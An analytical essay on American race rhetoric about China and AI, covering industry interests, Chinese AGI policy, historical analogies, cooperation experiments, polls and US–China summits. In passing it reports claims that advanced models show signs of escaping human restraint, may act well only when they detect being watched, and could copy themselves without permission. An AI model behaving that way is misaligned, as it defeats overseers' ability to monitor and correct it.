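A country can hurry because it wrongly believes a rival is hurrying. Since 2017, American politicians and executives have told the public that China is racing the United States for control of AI, and the case for racing depends on that claim being true.

### Two kinds of alarm

Race rhetoric is public language that presents AI development as a contest that one side must win and the other must lose. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI and would soon co-write *Superintelligence Strategy*, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "America Must Win the AI War". An estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind is not race rhetoric, although people often use such estimates to support it.

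Most race rhetoric expresses the fear that the rival may win. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, opens by calling advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat". Someone who has only this fear will want to speed up, whereas someone who fears only that AI systems may harm everyone, whoever builds them, will want everyone to slow down.

Many people warn about both losing the race and the race itself. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world, and that democracies and autocracies in a tight race would abandon caution. Amodei's September essay proposed slowing AI down and called a Chinese lead a grave danger. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, agreed with the proposal to "pace the frontier", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China*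 (2026).

Trump voiced alarm only about China that month. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears of AI to "hoaxes" and said that people who wanted to slow its development were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

A person can consistently think that AGI would be dangerous in anyone's hands and worse in a rival's. But holding both views can make fear of AGI a reason to build it faster. In Tan's model, for example, a state that trusts itself more than it trusts its rival becomes more eager to deploy as the possible disaster gets worse.

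### How the rhetoric spread

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to China to that plan. The article draws on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim.

Within months, a defence contractor and a think tank compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded the warning was a sales pitch.

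Other companies also invoked China to serve their own interests. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook about a privacy scandal in 2018, he said that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Wang later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That claim is hard to reconcile with America's share of the world's computing power, unless he meant only some kinds of government spending. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

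In these early years the rhetoric was mostly about markets and weapons. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials in 2021 and 2022 worried first about anyone misusing advanced AI, and then increasingly about China reaching AGI first. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out, it became popular in Washington to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. President Biden's advisers had already limited chip exports to China in October 2022, and these ideas gave them a stronger reason to continue.

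Trump's advisers kept the race rhetoric but changed the policy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy until March 2026, wanted the world to run on American technology and thought it better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agrees. Anthropic also wants America to beat China, but it opposes selling China the chips.

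People who say that America must win can therefore disagree about what winning means and how to do it. Their case for going faster also depends little on the size of America's lead. Wang wanted the government to act because America might fall behind, and Trump refused to slow down because America was ahead.

### Arguments against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful models test them for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". This argument was weak because Chinese companies already had to submit public chatbots to their own government before release, though mainly for checks on political content. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said he objected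 because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by their use, so the campaign about China may not have caused the veto.

The effect is easier to trace in May 2026. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and the White House had prepared an executive order in response. The order would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by security agencies up to 90 days before release. On May 21 Trump postponed the signing indefinitely while some of the invited executives were still on their way to Washington. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that".

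Sacks, who had left his post in March, had called Trump that day. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks believes regulation would make America lose a possibly existential race with China. But he also reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) reports that industry advocates also worried that slower releases could reduce profits.

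Some of the industry opposed the order, but Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it. They had the strongest models, ahead of those from Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies. Government safety tests before release also had the support of 79% of Republican voters in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules.

China was the public reason for the postponement, and probably one of several real ones. Government vetting continued anyway. A month later, the administration was approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, without the agreed procedure that the postponed order would have created.

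### Interests and sincere belief

Many of the people who talk about a race gain from it. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir, a data company whose chief executive warns of China owning AI, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay. According to Transformer, it manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, including in its requests for looser copyright rules and faster construction.

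AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them support from governments. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, collects similar criticisms from academic and policy writing, including that the story exaggerates what China can do.

None of this shows that the speakers are insincere. Someone who really expected AGI within a few years would buy shares in power companies, and real fear of the Chinese army would be a reason to sell software to the US army. Jason Matheny, who helped shape the export controls, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and was not selling chips. Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, although it would have applied to his own company, and then reportedly lobbied against a voluntary system two years later. That record is hard to explain by conviction or profit alone.

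Money can also spread a belief without making anyone lie. If companies and foundations pay for research, fellowships and campaigns by people who already fear a Chinese victory, policymakers in Washington will hear more from those people. The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim about China, but the claim should be judged on evidence from China.

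### Whether China is racing to AGI

The best evidence that Beijing isn't racing to AGI is its AI+ initiative of August 2025, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy. The words AGI and superintelligence don't appear in it. Its targets are for how widely AI is used, with more than 70% of people and organisations having the latest smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

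Official publications mostly treat AI the same way. People's Daily Online's *The intelligent economy* (2026) describes driverless mining trucks and robot arms in factories. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays from the party theory magazine 红旗文稿, Yang Jianlei calls AI a new "production tool" and criticises the West's reliance on piling up chips and electricity. Even the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI".

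These are public texts, and a government with a secret AGI project might publish the same ones. Large amounts of computing power are harder to hide, and Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's chips under central control, which a serious state project would need. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against a race, because most people who believe in the race think America is in it, and Washington hasn't taken over American companies' chips either.

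The third argument is based on funding. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese companies have less capital and can't buy the best chips, so their low spending is better evidence about their chances of winning than about whether they are trying to win.

Several Chinese companies want AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said so, and in 2026 some also began to discuss recursive self-improvement in public. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu is aiming for a next model that is "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may expect a very valuable product rather than permanent domination,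 which would give them a commercial reason to hurry but little reason to risk everything on being first.

They also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A laboratory that believed this would spend more on robots and less on larger language models.

The government has moved a little too. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as caution, since a government that had chosen a path would not need to explore several. The line still goes further than the AI+ initiative did seven months earlier. In July, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos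 Moment*. A government might do this to stop rivals from benefiting, or because it feared misuse.

Chinese writers also use the language of competition. 周力 (Zhou Li, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, describes governments and companies fighting for the high ground of future development, in an escalating "model race" that is narrowing the gap with America. But the essay's evidence is about test scores, low prices and models anyone can download, so the contest it describes is more for users and influence than for AGI.

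Others in China want AGI only under certain conditions. 范尧林 (Fan Yaolin, 2026), in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, argues that society needs general AI it can govern, meaning that people can observe what a system does, trace who was responsible and restrain it. Fan, who works at a research centre under the industry ministry, doubts that developers can build AGI first and add guardrails later, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being watched.

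On this evidence, some Chinese companies are probably trying to build AGI as fast as they can, partly to beat each other, but the Chinese government probably has not organised the country around getting there before America. Outsiders have found no evidence of the Manhattan Project that Altman described.

That weakens the third premise, but it doesn't make a long American pause safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side either races or holds back, and China seems to be doing neither. Its companies keep improving their models for ordinary commercial reasons. If they are seven months behind and could keep up their present pace without American models to learn from, they would take the lead in the eighth month of a pause, even if the Chinese government never decided to race.

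### The article in *Qiushi*

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026), an article on how countries should govern AI together. Most of it covers familiar subjects such as forged videos, attacks on power grids and the shortage of computing power in poor countries. But the article also says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human restraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

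According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language about threats to human existence in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers were more cautious. Some took the article as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understood 智能爆发, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of progress. The rest of the sentence fits the stronger meaning better, because a burst of progress wouldn't obviously give AI goals of its own. The journal evidently stood by the passage, because its website, 求是网, repeated it eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

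The passage had some precedent in earlier official statements. Xi Jinping had told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control. In September, however, Beijing dismissed American warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "fearmongering". The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks that weekend, including one to the security of China's political system. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China did not accept the calls to slow down. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for a slowdown either. It blames "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs, and recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and disease monitoring.

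The article could support either side of the question of whether China is racing. It expresses alarm about the technology without claiming that China must win, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a party that thinks only of domination. But party theorists would be unlikely to announce a race in an article about cooperation. Aschenbrenner's worry was always that the party would one day "wake up" to AGI, and then both fear it and want it. Party theorists who write about an intelligence explosion have at least heard of the idea that makes a small lead look decisive. Beijing's use of chips and money in 2027 will be better evidence than any journal article.

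### The German bomb

Twice in the twentieth century, the United States ran hard against a rival that was doing much less than Americans feared.

German chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following autumn the German army was paying for research on it. Physicists who had fled from Hitler knew how good their former colleagues were. In a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Fear of a German bomb led to both the British and American bomb programmes.

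In early 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. German physicists continued a small reactor project but never achieved a sustained chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, meanwhile, grew to about 130,000 workers. The Allies learned how little progress Germany had made only in late 1944, when an American scientific mission read German physicists' papers in newly liberated Strasbourg.

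By then the project no longer depended on its original purpose of beating Germany to the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after hearing that Germany had no significant bomb programme, but almost everyone else stayed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. At that point nobody had checked whether Germany was racing to build a bomb.

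The Allies' mistake was reasonable. Germany had the scientists, the uranium and a government that would have used the bomb, and because of secrecy on both sides the error lasted more than two years. Even a small chance of Hitler alone having atomic bombs might have justified the expense, so the mistake doesn't show that the Allies should have waited. Nor does it show that fears about China are equally mistaken. Anyone can download many of China's best models and find that they are months behind, while nobody outside Germany could examine its reactor.

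### The missile gap

The error about Soviet missiles was of a different kind. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies then estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and in 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 500 by the early 1960s. Perhaps it could have, with an all-out effort. But its first missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so Khrushchev built only a handful, waited for a better design, and boasted to hide how few he had.

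Interests influenced the estimates here too. The US Air Force, which would operate most of America's new missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. President Eisenhower doubted it existed, partly because spy planes had found no large missile force, but he didn't want to reveal what they had photographed.

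Satellite pictures showed in 1961 that America was far ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained in 1967 that these had been insurance against a Soviet build-up that was then only theoretically possible. The Soviet Union later did build up its forces, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than America. This was probably partly a response to the American missiles and to the Soviet retreat from Cuba in 1962, so the false belief that America was behind may have helped to start a real arms race.

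Planners who prepare for an all-out Chinese effort because they can't rule it out are reasoning like the analysts of 1958, who counted the missiles the Soviet Union could build instead of the ones it was building. They could still be right about China. The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles when Americans feared hundreds, but Chinese developers already have models close to the best American ones. Satellites could also count missile sites, which took years to build, but they can't show what a government wants from AI. If Beijing decided tomorrow to race for AGI, its companies would already have much of what they needed, and outsiders might not know for months.

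## Whether race rhetoric makes cooperation harder

The American and Chinese governments can't see each other's plans for AGI, so each judges the other's plans partly by its public statements. Some researchers think American talk of a race therefore makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety, and may start a race if there isn't one already.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written a few months after China published its 2017 plan. They separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of the race narrative, and warned of neglected safety and a higher chance of conflict. They wanted people to describe AI in ways that would encourage collaboration. CNAS (2019) publicised a similar warning, seven years before its report *Red Lines* called Chinese AI a serious threat. On this view, the perception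 of a race endangered each country more than falling behind did, because it would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to join the race if the story takes hold.

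Rhetoric could hurt cooperation in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence:

| Mechanism | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The rival takes the words as a statement of intent | Chinese officials cite American speeches when they refuse talks, and react to the speeches even when American policy hasn't changed |
| People who advise caution lose influence at home | Politicians reject safety rules by pointing to the rival, and safety officials lose posts or budgets |
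| Contact with the rival becomes suspect | Researchers hold fewer joint meetings, and those who attend have to defend themselves |
| Each side starts the race it feared | Both governments spend more and hide more after the rhetoric gets stronger, and each blames the other |

Actions can have all these effects too. If Washington announces a race and restricts chip exports in the same month, and Beijing then cancels a meeting, it is hard to tell whether the announcement or the restriction caused the cancellation.

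### How Beijing reads American words

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that talk of a race could be taken as a sign of intent, and that it encourages officials to interpret even precautions as strategic moves. If the United States proposed that it and China both stop training larger models for a year, a Chinese official who thought America wanted safer AI might consider it, but one who thought America wanted to dominate would suspect a trick to preserve its lead.

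Xiao also worries about accidents. If a Chinese AI system failed and disrupted an American network, Washington would have to decide quickly whether the disruption was an attack. The less the two governments trust each other, the more likely they are to mistake a fault for an attack.

The US government has given Beijing reason to worry. It began its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". A Chinese adviser who wanted to share safety research with the Americans would have to explain why China should help a country with that goal.

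Yet the Chinese government did not respond by announcing a race of its own. Its AI+ initiative came out a month later and didn't mention AGI. Over the following year Chinese leaders talked more about safety. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, that the speech was the first known time Xi had mentioned losing control of AI specifically.

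Arcesati doubts that Xi means quite what Western safety researchers mean by "control", which in Chinese policy can also refer to politics or cybersecurity. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, suggests that Beijing took little interest in the safety of the models themselves when Chinese models were far behind, and takes more now that they are near the frontier. If Lu is right, Chinese progress affected Beijing's interest in safety more than anything American politicians said. The speech is still evidence against the idea that American race rhetoric had silenced concern about safety in Beijing.

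Race rhetoric may have encouraged China to set up its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The analyst Kendra Schaefer describes the organization as a bid to compete with the United States over how the world governs AI. A country that feels shut out by a rival may still want to cooperate with other countries.

Beijing also reacts to American achievements that come without rhetoric. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that its politicians had been deeply impressed when AlphaGo, a Google program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. China's 2017 plan, which alarmed Washington, was therefore partly a response to that match.

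### Advocates of caution in Washington

The effect of race rhetoric on American politics is easier to see. Opponents of safety rules cited China when arguing against California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Trump gave competition with China as his reason for postponing a voluntary testing scheme in May 2026.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this kind of choice a "deregulation sacrifice" and shows how widely politicians share the language behind it. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that "we want to win". Sam Altman asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". Two years earlier, he had suggested to another Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models. His company's interests and the president had both changed since then, but no one at a hearing about beating China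 was likely to ask him about his earlier proposal.

Safety institutions lost standing as well. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), by the researcher Yaqi Li, describes the changes during the first year of Trump's second term. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety within hours of taking office. In June 2025 the government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, renaming it CAISI, and by December the international network of such institutes had dropped the word too. Li associates "safety" with a risk that countries share and "security" with an advantage that one country holds over another.

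China was only one reason for these changes. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's order because it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", a complaint about Democrats. CAISI also continued to test models under its new name. Race rhetoric gave opponents of regulation an argument that was hard to answer, but many of them would have opposed it anyway.

There is less evidence about whether cautious people in Beijing have lost influence for the same reason. In February 2025 Chinese institutions founded the China AI Development and Safety Research Network (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA's experts as genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks and sees signs that they may have influenced Xi. It lists three obstacles to their working with the United States: uncertainty about the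 future of CAISI, the Trump administration's preference for talking about opportunity, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. Race rhetoric is part of the hawkish attitudes and perhaps also of the preference for talking about opportunity.

### Meetings that continued

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) predicted that an AI race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", would reduce cooperation and dialogue between research groups. In AI safety, the opposite seems to have happened.

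The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. The talks continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. The participants wrote a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms, and updated it in January 2026. Leading scientists from both countries have also met five times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including one against copying itself without human permission.

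Li, who has worked at research centres in Shanghai, argues that this cooperation intensified while cooperation between the governments broke down. Private foundations paid for much of it, so no politician could end it by cutting a budget. Climate cooperation, which had depended on presidents and their envoys, shrank when Trump withdrew his support in his first term.

Suspicion can also leave these meetings with little effect on policy, even if they continue for years. The Americans who attend mostly belong to different professional circles from those who brief Congress on China. Nobody has a procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the agency that writes American technical standards. Many of the Chinese participants work for institutions close to the state, so their American colleagues can't be sure whose opinions they are hearing.

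Some contact has become riskier too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its leading AI researchers and executives in early 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying that also investigated academics. In 2021 it charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with hiding his links to China, and dropped the case a year later. Such cases make scientists afraid to work with Chinese colleagues, but they come from a fear of spying that would exist even without talk of a race to AGI.

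### What experiments have found

Experiments can isolate the effect of rhetoric because the researcher decides who hears which message. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known one in a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American adults and published it in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group, the control group, read nothing more. Each of the other three read a short news article with a different message:

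- **National advantage:** America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior official of the National Security Council.
- **Danger of the race:** an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

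Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether people agreed that America should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. They also asked whether America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of America's advantages.

Only the message about the danger of the race made much difference, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The nationalist message did little to change either answer, so the experiment appears to be evidence against the idea that race rhetoric turns the public against cooperation.

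But the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding that America should win it, not the effect of hearing about a race for the first time. Oddly, Hawking's article had no clear effect, although it warned of the same war. Perhaps people found Musk more convincing, or the appeal to humanity distracted them from the danger.

On average, people in Zhang and Dafoe's survey weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05). People who had read the warning about the race were more likely to see a conflict between the two. Voters may therefore need someone to explain that building more military AI could make an agreement with China less likely.

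In 2025 a member of the forum LessWrong tried a more frightening message on 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel. According to *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about half of them first imagined being president of the United States and hearing from advisers that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself, that China would soon put the system in charge of its military, and that America should attack at once. All 42 then estimated how likely several kinds of cooperation were in the next 100 years.

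| Event | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates rose, with a combined p-value of 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in 25. But participants were predicting cooperation, not saying whether they wanted it, and readers of a forum about AI risk aren't typical of other people. About eight of those who read the scenario (38%) authorised the attack.

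Two similar experiments with 39 and 40 Americans found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. One used another crisis scenario, in which 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised a strike on China. The other asked people a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence.

These experiments were too small to rule out an effect. If answers on a seven-point scale typically vary by about 1.5 points, two groups of 20 have to differ by almost a full point for the difference to be statistically significant. Average agreement that no single country should have sole control was already above 6 out of 7, so it could hardly have risen that much.

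### What Americans want

Polls suggest that Americans want their country to lead in AI, but not at the expense of everything else. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54% to 34%).

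Many also believed that America had already lost its lead. When asked which country was more advanced in AI, 36% chose China and 12% chose the United States, while 18% thought they were equal and 33% weren't sure. Most tests of the models show the United States ahead. Zhang and Dafoe found a milder version of the same mistake in 2018, before most Americans had heard much about an AI race, so politicians' speeches can't be its only cause.

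RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) draws on a survey of 2,000 people. When asked how worried they would be if China became the world leader in AI, 38% answered 10 out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China. RAND concludes that the worry comes from general feelings about China, not from fears about AI. If so, a politician who stopped calling AI a race might not change that worry much.

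RAND also overstates its results when it treats them as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest they must win, because its survey asked how important leadership was without mentioning any trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey that did mention one. Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and most preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China as a result. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, another Change Research survey had found majorities both for stricter rules and for slowing China's AI development.

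None of the three polls asked about an agreement with China, and a voter who accepts stricter American rules might still reject one. But public opinion doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to caution. Trump postponed the voluntary testing scheme after calls from a few influential men, when most of his voters supported government testing. So rhetoric can affect policy even if it persuades only a few influential people.

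### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

If race rhetoric prevented cooperation between governments, we would expect to see fewer agreements when it was strongest. The record since 2023 doesn't follow that pattern:

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England | The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI |
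| May 2024 | First talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi met in Lima | They agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | AI summit in Paris | China signed the declaration, but the United States did not |
| May 2026 | Trump visited Beijing | The leaders discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing |
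| September 2026 | Xi visited Washington | The governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen | They agreed that guardrails were needed and that humans should be involved in military decisions |

The Geneva meeting shows how little talks can achieve even when the language is milder. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American export restrictions, and the two sides never held a second round under Biden. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that Biden's administration treated AI as a race America could lead without necessarily winning, while Trump's believes America can and should win it.

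Relations looked worse in 2025. That September, White House official Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that America rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When Li wrote the essay on research cooperation, the two governments had no joint framework for AI, and Li thought they might not get one under Trump. After the Beijing visit in May 2026, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called it uncertain whether newly announced channels for dialogue would lead to anything. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, was similarly skeptical four days before Xi arrived in Washington.

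American race rhetoric was at its height that month, with Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" and Trump's "whoever wins AI wins". Less than two weeks after Trump's remark, the American and Chinese governments agreed to regularly discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

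The two governments described their planned talks differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly comical, but an incident channel won't work well unless both sides agree on what counts as an incident, and the glossary from the Brookings and Tsinghua talks could help them do that.

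In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might hold back AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States had tightened chip export restrictions just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump nevertheless spoke of "joint guardrails" afterward.

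The next day Bessent, the official who had used the most alarming language about China, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

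So strong race rhetoric does not stop leaders from agreeing to talk or endorsing principles that require no sacrifice. None of the agreements in the table requires either country to slow down, reveal secrets or admit inspectors. Race rhetoric should do most harm to agreements that require such concessions, because a president who has called AI a contest for survival would find it hard to defend giving up an advantage. The two countries have not made such an agreement under either president, so the record can't show whether milder language would have made one possible.

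### Hostile words and the treaty of 1987

People who think rhetoric matters little can point to Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in December 1987. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Six months before the signing, Reagan had demanded in a speech in West Berlin that Gorbachev tear down the Berlin Wall.

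The years in between weaken this example. In September 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov said that recent events had dispelled any illusion that Reagan's policy might improve. That November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the Able Archer exercise, and some Soviet forces went on alert in case it was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them America had no such intention.

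In January 1984 Reagan gave a much friendlier speech, imagining an ordinary Soviet couple and an American couple sheltering from the rain together and finding how much they had in common. By the time he signed the treaty he had met Gorbachev three times, and in Moscow in 1988 he said the phrase "evil empire" had belonged to "another time, another era".

This history supports the idea that a rival takes hostile words as a sign of intent, but the Soviet Union was responding to American actions as well as words. It walked out of the missile talks in November 1983 because American missiles had started to arrive in West Germany. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also probably did more for the treaty than Reagan's change of tone.

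The nuclear test ban of 1963 is similar. That June, President Kennedy gave a speech asking Americans to reconsider their attitude towards the Soviet Union. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty eight weeks after the speech. But Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before Kennedy spoke. In both cases, friendlier language seems to have helped leaders who already had other reasons to make a deal.

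### Whether the rivalry comes first

Race rhetoric may also be a symptom of rivalry and have little effect of its own. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the language reflected "real shifts in strategy", as companies competed for researchers and states announced that they wanted to lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who studied games about AI development, think powerful actors will always be tempted to see AI as a race because AI could bring them so much money and power. But the players had heard politicians talk about a race, so they may have brought the idea into the games.

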